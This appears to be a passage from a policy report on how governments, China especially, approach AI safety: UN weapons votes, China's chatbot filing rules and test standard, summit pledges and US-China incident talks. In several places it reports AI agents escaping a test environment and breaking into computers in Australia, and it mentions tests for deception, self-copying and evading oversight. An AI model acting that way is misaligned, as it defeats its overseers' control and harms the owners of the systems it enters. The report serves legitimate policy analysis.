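The second resolution concerned nuclear weapons. In it, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The First Committee approved it by 115–8–44 and the full Assembly by 118–9–44. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan did not.

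A government could vote against this text without wanting machines to launch missiles. The United States had agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The text also referred to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers and their allies often dislike, and that may also explain many of the abstentions.

Of these resolutions, the one on nuclear command is the most closely related to catastrophic risk, since a false alarm in such a system could kill millions of people. It received 118 votes in favour, more than 50 of which must have come from the Group of 77, even if every other UN member supported it. Those governments were willing to have the Assembly address at least one possible AI catastrophe.

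### From weapons to frontier models

The votes on autonomous weapons show that developing countries do not oppose all restrictions on technology. Nearly every member of the Group of 77 that took part in the 2025 vote supported work towards an instrument, and whole regions have asked for a binding one. The group's defence of its "policy space" on AI therefore can't mean that governments should reject every international limit.

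The votes are much weaker evidence of how governments view limits on civilian frontier models. Most of the governments that voted yes do not make autonomous weapons, so a ban would mainly restrain armies stronger than their own. They would still give something up, since cheap autonomous drones might one day help a small army defend a long border. But a poor country would lose many more uses if it went without a general-purpose model. A model that can help someone write malicious software may also translate medical advice for a rural clinic. A government could therefore sensibly agree to ban autonomous weapons and still resist a rule that delayed such a model.

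The priority objection, that talk of runaway AI distracts from real suffering, also has little force against weapons treaties. Reuters mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so governments can regard them as a present danger. A government can therefore hold this objection and still vote for every autonomous weapons resolution.

The ICRC's worry about unpredictable weapons resembles the worry about losing control of a frontier AI system, and supporters of limits in both fields want humans to make the final decisions. A government that accepts this principle for weapons has one less reason to reject it for AI models. Whether it would accept a particular limit depends on what it would have to give up, and the behaviour of China and India on weapons suggests that countries become less enthusiastic about limits as their own capabilities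 grow.

Governments treated weapons limits and access to technology as separate issues at a First Committee meeting in 2024. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that delegates approved that year's text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. A draft on international cooperation over peaceful uses passed by only 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions. Pakistan complained at the same meeting that discriminatory exceptions had undermined the credibility of export controls, and China said that controls on even a small share of trade could cover the most advanced equipment. A limit on civilian frontier models would raise both issues, because it would be a safety measure applied to technology these governments want for peaceful purposes.

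## China's AI safety rules at home

China regulates AI services strictly, but nearly all its binding rules concern the content those services provide to the public and the treatment of their users. Chinese experts discuss frontier risk mainly in a non-binding guidance document. At the UN, Chinese diplomats ask for human control of AI and complain about other countries' restrictions.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online speech. Its AI rules grew out of older rules for the internet. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, begins with the regulation of recommendation algorithms in March 2022. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion had to file them with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. The government extended this approach to deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and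 to chatbots that August.

### How a company launches a chatbot

China's main rules for offering chatbots to the public are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a start-up can train a chatbot and let its own engineers use it without following the measures.

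Before the launch, the company must get its training data from lawful sources and take steps against discrimination. The service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and the company has to keep it from producing prohibited content, such as separatism, extremism, obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator through its local cyberspace office. The wording is vague, but a public chatbot that discusses almost any topic is likely to qualify. In Beijing, officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A company that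 only builds an app on someone else's filed model can register the app locally.

China added 446 generative AI services to its national list in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 apps that use filed models. Digital Policy Alert reports 48 new filings for January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and another 72 for March and April. By the end of April, the totals were 868 filed services and 530 registered apps. The procedure is clearly routine, but these figures do not show how many applicants the regulator rejected or how many gave up.

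Once a chatbot is running, the company that operates it must label the images and videos the chatbot generates. Since September 2025, separate labelling rules have required a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's data. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. The company must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service in serious cases or if the company refuses to comply.

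### What the national standard tests

The detailed test is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, so it is not law in itself. But the authorities wrote it to support filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its chatbot on the list.

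| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Automated check of training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Safety of answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
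| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit on refusals covers questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, which a general chatbot should answer. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and public order, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of others, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. The list does not include loss of control or a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would probably still fail under the headings for terrorism, danger to health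 or "other content prohibited by laws".

The pass mark also suits ordinary content better than catastrophic risk. If one answer in ten contains an insult or a false claim, the harm is usually limited, but a single good answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster. The test samples only a model's answers to questions, so it would not reveal whether a model working on its own would disobey instructions or try to evade monitoring.

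Some of the standard's technical requirements are also useful for more powerful systems. Companies must check their models for backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs, and separate the computers that train a model from those that run the service. These requirements mostly protect against attackers and data leaks.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft the standard, along with universities and a police research institute. These companies therefore helped write a test that their smaller rivals are expected to pass. Critics of incumbents make a similar complaint about rules made abroad. A large company can also more easily afford to maintain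 a library of 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords and update it every week. Neither fact shows that the drafters intended to keep anyone out of the market.

### How much of this is political control

Political control is plainly one purpose of these rules. The standard sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each risk under socialist values, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for privacy or intellectual property. However, discrimination gets as many test questions per risk as the political categories, and the state also has largely nonpolitical reasons to protect consumers.

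The enforcement record is similarly mixed. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI services. Its targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By 6 July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information and dealt with nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest of official notices. The next stage was to cover false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

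The campaign is good evidence that companies cannot treat the filing and labelling rules as optional. It is much weaker evidence of motives, because the regulator's totals do not separate a missing label on an advertisement from a post that embarrassed the Communist Party. Officials can use a rule against "false and harmful information" to stop a medical hoax or to suppress criticism. Other cases point to ordinary social concerns. In January, a court heard the appeal in China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over pornographic content, according to Merits & Tree.

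The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal more with psychological harm, and a government with no interest in censorship could have adopted most of them. They cover chatbots that imitate people and build a relationship with the user. Companies may not deliberately blur the line between person and machine, or design a service to replace real social life, control users' minds or make them dependent. They also may not exploit people's illness or age to make them spend money. Minors and older people receive extra protection.

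Merits & Tree reports that if a human-like service causes harm, the company cannot reduce its responsibility by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour". This provision is relevant to more autonomous systems because it gives companies a reason to keep their systems under control, but it covers only one type of service and works mainly through liability after something has gone wrong.

### Frontier risk in the safety framework

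Chinese guidance gives much more weight to frontier risk than the chatbot test does. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and might one day try to take control from humans. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also manages the chatbot standard, said it wrote the framework to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which directly links China's domestic policy to its diplomacy.

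The committee published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first version but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework's coverage of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as part of a significant change from the first version. It also notes that the Communist Party's concern with "information content risks" was as strong as before. The committee had also become more worried about open-source models.

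Framework 2.0 added a governance principle that combines trustworthy use with preventing AI from escaping human control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap", China Daily (2025) reports. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The CAC's decision to publish the commentary suggests that the regulator does not see talk of catastrophe as a Western distraction.

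Framework 2.0 is not legally binding, and compliance is not a licence condition. The Carnegie Endowment treats it as a guide to the standards that China may write next. The authorities issued the chatbot standard in April 2025, five months before Framework 2.0, so the standard could not have drawn on it. But they already had the first framework, and still left weapons capability and loss of control off the standard's list of 31 risks. China issued a further version of the framework in September 2026.

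None of the rules described here requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risk before training or using it. The exemption for unreleased systems is a large gap, since a model can cause harm before it is released. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company could face punishment under cybersecurity or criminal law, but the 2023 measures would not have required it to test for that behaviour first.

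Officials may nevertheless demand more in private than the published rules contain. They can question a company during its security assessment, and a state laboratory could test a model for dangerous knowledge without announcing it. So although China has not published a binding test for catastrophic risk, Chinese developers may still face one. Outsiders can at least check a published duty. Illinois, for example, passed a law in July 2026 that requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Merits & Tree.

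### Newer laws and plans

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and gave AI safety a firmer legal basis. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk assessment and safety supervision. The article sets no specific standard for developers to meet. The amendments also raised some maximum fines, which matters for chatbot companies because the 2023 measures rely partly on that law for penalties.

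In the spring of 2026, ten Chinese government departments published trial measures on ethical review of AI, three agencies issued guidance on AI agents, and TC260 released an ethics guideline for AI applications, according to Merits & Tree. The government has tended to regulate one kind of service at a time and still has no general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it would speed up the legislation.

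An official from that agency gave more detail on 3 November. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, China plans safety standards that cover AI from development to operation, partly to prevent loss of control. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Such rules could close the gap for unreleased models, depending on whether they are binding and which systems they cover. The official also promised transition periods, room for companies to experiment and continued support for open AI development. The plan therefore gives little sign that China wants to slow its own companies down.

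### Strict rules at home and complaints abroad

Critics can point out that China makes companies file their chatbots with the government and bars services that break its rules from being offered to the public, yet attacks barriers, monopolies and exclusive groups at the UN. China replies that every state may regulate AI on its own territory, and that it objects only when one state limits what another can develop or buy.

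The domestic rules mostly support the Chinese reply. Article 20 of the Interim Measures applies the 2023 initiative's principle that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where they sell. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Chinese companies also face filing and content rules. The measures call for "equal emphasis on development and security", the phrase Chinese diplomats use at the UN.

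Foreign companies can pass the process, at least for some products. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services for phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed their filings. But Merits & Tree also reports that Samsung had agreed to use models from ModelBest, a Beijing company, in several of its leading phones, so Samsung's filing does not show that a foreign-made model passed the Chinese test.

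The Chinese argument applies to the choices of governments, not those of individual users. Jia Guide defended countries' right to choose their AI products, but he did not say that people in China should be able to choose a chatbot their government has blocked. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines" to obstruct other countries' AI development, although it requires chatbots on its own market to follow an official ideology. The two positions are compatible if China objects only to one country obstructing another. They leave little room in the Chinese market for a foreign developer that is willing to obey safety rules but unwilling to censor political answers.

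Different parts of the government also speak for China in different places. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules and leave a new international AI organisation to represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN. This division of work may explain some of the mismatch between the rules and the speeches, rather than a deliberate double standard.

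China's own export plans are much harder for its diplomats to defend. In October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the restrictions would cover source code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. They would apply to models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use and safety. "Important data" is a broad Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

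The Commerce Ministry justified the plan by saying that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. It said the controls would help keep AI under human control. American officials defend their chip controls on similar grounds. Yet on 24 November, the month after China proposed its own controls, Fu Cong complained to the Security Council about the overstretching of national security.

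The Chinese proposal differs from American policy in that it is still a draft, and the thresholds reported by The Straits Times depend on the technology rather than the buyer's country, whereas American controls single out China. Technology that is already open source would be exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. A university in Nairobi could therefore still download many Chinese models, but a Kenyan company that wanted a Chinese developer to install a closed model on its servers might have to wait for Beijing's permission.

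Licensing would also let Chinese officials approve sales to one country and refuse them to another, even if the rule names neither. If China adopts the plan, its diplomats can still oppose controls that single out particular countries, but they will find it much harder to argue that a government has no good reason to keep powerful AI from foreign buyers.

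## China's part in frontier safety pledges

China has signed several international statements that acknowledge frontier risk, but it has not joined those under which governments would agree on detailed tests or limits. It signed the declarations from the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits. At Seoul in 2024, it attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. In 2026 it agreed to bilateral talks with the United States on AI risk, although at the UN it criticises exclusive groups.

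None of these pledges is legally binding. Governments made some of them, and companies and research institutes made the rest. The Chinese government does not have to honor a pledge signed by a company, and companies do not have to publish anything when their government signs one.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named problems of control. They acknowledged catastrophic risk much more plainly than China had in the AI initiative it announced the month before.

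The Bletchley signatories promised mainly to study these risks together. Each government would write its own policies, and the declaration accepts that approaches may differ "based on national circumstances". It says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but it sets no test they must pass. It also welcomes help for developing countries to build AI capacity. Eleven members of the Group of 77 signed, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

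A smaller group made a more practical promise on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China was not among them, and the list of participants does not show whether it refused to join or was never asked. The same ten countries and the EU appear in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, issued in May 2024. Singapore was the only Group of 77 member among them.

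The ministerial statement of 22 May 2024 is a better test, because China was at the meeting. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe risk" and on testing guidelines, but that China was not part of the agreement. One such risk was a model that develops ways to evade human oversight. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* explains that the thresholds would mark the point at which a system's risks were unacceptable without safeguards. The ministers set no thresholds in Seoul.

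The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries. Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped out, and Mexico and New Zealand had joined. Ten members of the Group of 77 signed, so China could not easily have dismissed the statement as a Western project. The governments in Seoul undertook to look for a common answer on which risks were too great, a decision that Bletchley had left to each government.

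That difference may explain China's decision. Alternatively, Beijing may have disliked how a group of American allies had drafted the text, or its delegation may have lacked permission to sign. China had proposed testing by risk level seven months earlier, but it stayed out of an agreement to define the levels.

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, gave safety less prominence. China and about 60 other signatories backed a statement that called for open, inclusive and safe AI, wider access to the technology and less market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. China's signature is therefore better evidence of its views on access than on frontier risk, and the same is true of the New Delhi declaration a year later.

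### The military summits

China became more reluctant to endorse joint statements at a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, it joined more than 60 countries, including the United States, in a general call for the responsible military use of AI. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with more detail on risk assessment and human control. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and China and the United States were not among them.

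These summits mostly deal with military uses of AI, so they are only indirect evidence on frontier models. As at the civilian summits, China supported the general text but withheld its support from later, more detailed ones. The United States also refused its support in A Coruña, so this reluctance is not peculiar to China.

### What Chinese companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government described them as the first such commitments to include companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the Chinese signatory. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese developers, joined later, as did two American companies.

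The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A company could keep these promises by choosing a very high threshold, but outsiders could at least read and criticise it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body close to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and support research on frontier safety. Many more Chinese companies signed these commitments than the Seoul ones, but the domestic commitments did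 not ask companies to set thresholds for severe risk or say when they would stop developing or deploying a model.

Suppose one of the companies found that its newest model could give a novice detailed help with making a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would have to compare the result with a threshold it had already set, and hold the model back if its safeguards were inadequate. The Chinese commitments might have led the company to run such a test, but its managers would decide whether to release the model, subject to any demands from the regulator.

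Two other Chinese projects deal more directly with frontier risk. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other states. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It gives foreigners a Chinese partner to talk to, but it began as a network with few staff of its own and has no power to inspect companies.

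In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should never accept. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line, but that several had crossed yellow lines, for instance on persuasion. It published further tests in February 2026, including tests of deception and of models' ability to copy themselves.

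This framework, written by Chinese scientists, is the closest Chinese equivalent to what the Seoul signatories promised. But it comes from a laboratory and an advisory organisation, so it does not fulfil Zhipu's promise or bind DeepSeek or any other company.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Chinese companies have a poor record of publishing the safety policies they pledged in Seoul. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. The list included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but not the Chinese signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, and five signatories from other countries were also missing from the list.

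The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded the safety practices of eight developers that same month. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got no higher than a D, but the American companies Meta and xAI did about as badly. The institute had given Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its previous index, in July 2025.

The institute gives companies credit for what they publish, which probably makes the Chinese companies look worse than they are. A company that already reports to a regulator has less reason to report to the public. But the official chatbot test has gaps, so the regulator may not have the information missing from the public record either.

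DeepSeek shows that companies' safety practices can improve. It released its R1 model in January 2025 with little safety information, but added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the model that September. The evaluation mostly tested whether R1 would give harmful answers. It also came after the model could already be downloaded, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul summits focused on finding dangers before release.

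Chinese companies have not shown that they kept all their safety pledges. This is weak evidence about the government's sincerity, since American companies also broke or delayed promises while their government took various positions. But it makes it harder for China to argue that it doesn't need common thresholds because its own system is already adequate.

### Talks with Washington before 2026

Chinese officials have sometimes voiced more suspicion of safety talks in private than in public. The US and Chinese governments discussed AI dangers in Switzerland in 2024, after their presidents met in California in 2023. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national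 security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

If the account is right, it is the best evidence that Beijing has held something like the gatekeeping objection to safety limits themselves, an objection it does not make in its UN speeches. The account calls for considerable caution because Sullivan was describing his rivals' motives and the newspaper does not give the nationality of its four sources. A delegation might also raise export controls simply because it cared about them most.

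The two sides still agreed on one point. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The narrower version matches the White House's announcement at the time. It would allow a command system to use software that scans satellite images for missile launches, even though errors in that software could mislead the president making the decision.

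The understanding did not provide for inspections, and neither government planned to let a machine make that decision. But it was still a shared limit on a catastrophic use of AI, and China accepted it from the United States, which it accuses of seeking hegemony.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Talks resumed in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had alarmed both governments. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together.

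Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the next exchange, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the exchange was part of wider trade consultations. This made it easy for China to keep discussing safety and export controls together.

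Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government instead published its own account of what it had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
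| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The US and Chinese accounts are almost identical in substance. Both describe talks and a way to report incidents, and neither defines an incident or mentions a limit on training or release. The dispute over the name was mostly about Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to use its own.

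Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, but the White House uses the new term for AI in general. An agreement on "SI incidents" therefore doesn't mean the two countries agree that such a system is coming or would be dangerous. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

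### What followed in November

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent described a broader agenda than either September text. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would bring China closer to the subject of the Seoul statement, but it would not oblige either side to adopt a common threshold.

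In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had done in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

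Under Triolo's first condition, China's plan to make developers disclose incidents becomes part of its foreign policy, because officials cannot pass on a warning they never receive. But a warning may reveal what a company's model can do, which neither side will want its main competitor to know. As of 17 November, no public statement specified who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

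The talks promised for November were still due on that date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later. Reports of their meeting do not mention a separate round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two governments held the talks on schedule.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more than those from September. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's version, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts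 to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

Taken literally, Bessent's version would go much further than China's narrow proposal to ban autonomous weapons or the American position in Geneva that same week. He also did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The Chinese account is the safer guide to what Xi accepted.

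The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

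The contacts continued even though Washington tightened its controls again. According to Global Times, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety on 19 November. According to the American newspaper, export controls had crowded out the safety talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that by early December the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

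### China and exclusive groups

The table shows how China responded to each government pledge.

| Pledge | Other participants | Main promise | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 (military) | More than 60 countries | Responsible use in general | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 27 countries and the EU | Study frontier risk; national policies | Signed |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU, 10 companies | Cooperation on safety testing | Not on the list |
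| Seoul ministerial, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Shared risk thresholds and testing guidelines | Attended, did not sign |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 (military) | About 60 countries | More detailed guidance | Did not endorse |
| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | United States | Humans decide on nuclear use | Agreed |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories | Open, inclusive and safe AI | Signed |
| A Coruña, 2026 (military) | 35 countries | Twenty principles | Did not endorse |
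| Dialogue and channel, 2026 | United States | Talks; incident warnings | Agreed |

The breadth of membership does not explain which texts China signed, and the host country explains little more. The Bletchley summit and the Seoul ministerial had almost the same members, but China signed only the Bletchley text. It also agreed to two bilateral arrangements. China signed texts at summits in Britain, France and the Netherlands, all of which are American allies. It refused to sign two texts in South Korea, but also one in Spain.

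A text's subject only partly explains whether China signs it. China signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which stressed access and development, but it also signed the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe. Legal force cannot explain the differences, because none of the texts is binding. How much governments would have to agree on fits China's choices best. China accepts shared descriptions of danger but has avoided shared thresholds and detailed guidance. However, there are only nine cases, and relations with Washington and Seoul changed for many other reasons over the same years.

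The bilateral talks fit that pattern, since each side keeps its own rules, but they are narrower than any of the groups China criticises. China's defence would be that it opposes groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. On the talks' present terms, this is a fair distinction. Sharing warnings about a runaway agent does not deny any country chips, and two rivals may speak more frankly without the other 191 UN member states present. China has also not used the dialogue to reject a role for the UN, whereas Trump opposes global rules while pursuing talks with Xi.

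The defence would be weaker if the two governments moved from warnings to standards. If they agreed on how to test a model for biological risks, and customers and regulators elsewhere came to expect the same test, a developer in Nairobi or São Paulo would have to follow rules that its government had not helped write. The Congolese foreign minister's complaint about being a mere recipient of standards would then apply to Beijing as much as to Washington.

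## China as a leading AI power and a voice for developing countries

China is an established developer of AI models but a latecomer in the chips that run them. Its best developers are a few months behind the American leaders in at least one important field, and US export controls block their access to the most powerful processors. Most developing countries lag in both, so China shares part of their complaint, but it also has products to sell them.

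### China's position in models, computing power and use

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap may be wider or narrower in other fields, but a lag of about half a year puts China close to the frontier. The short lag also matters for safety because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A hacking ability that an American company restricts could therefore be freely available within the year.

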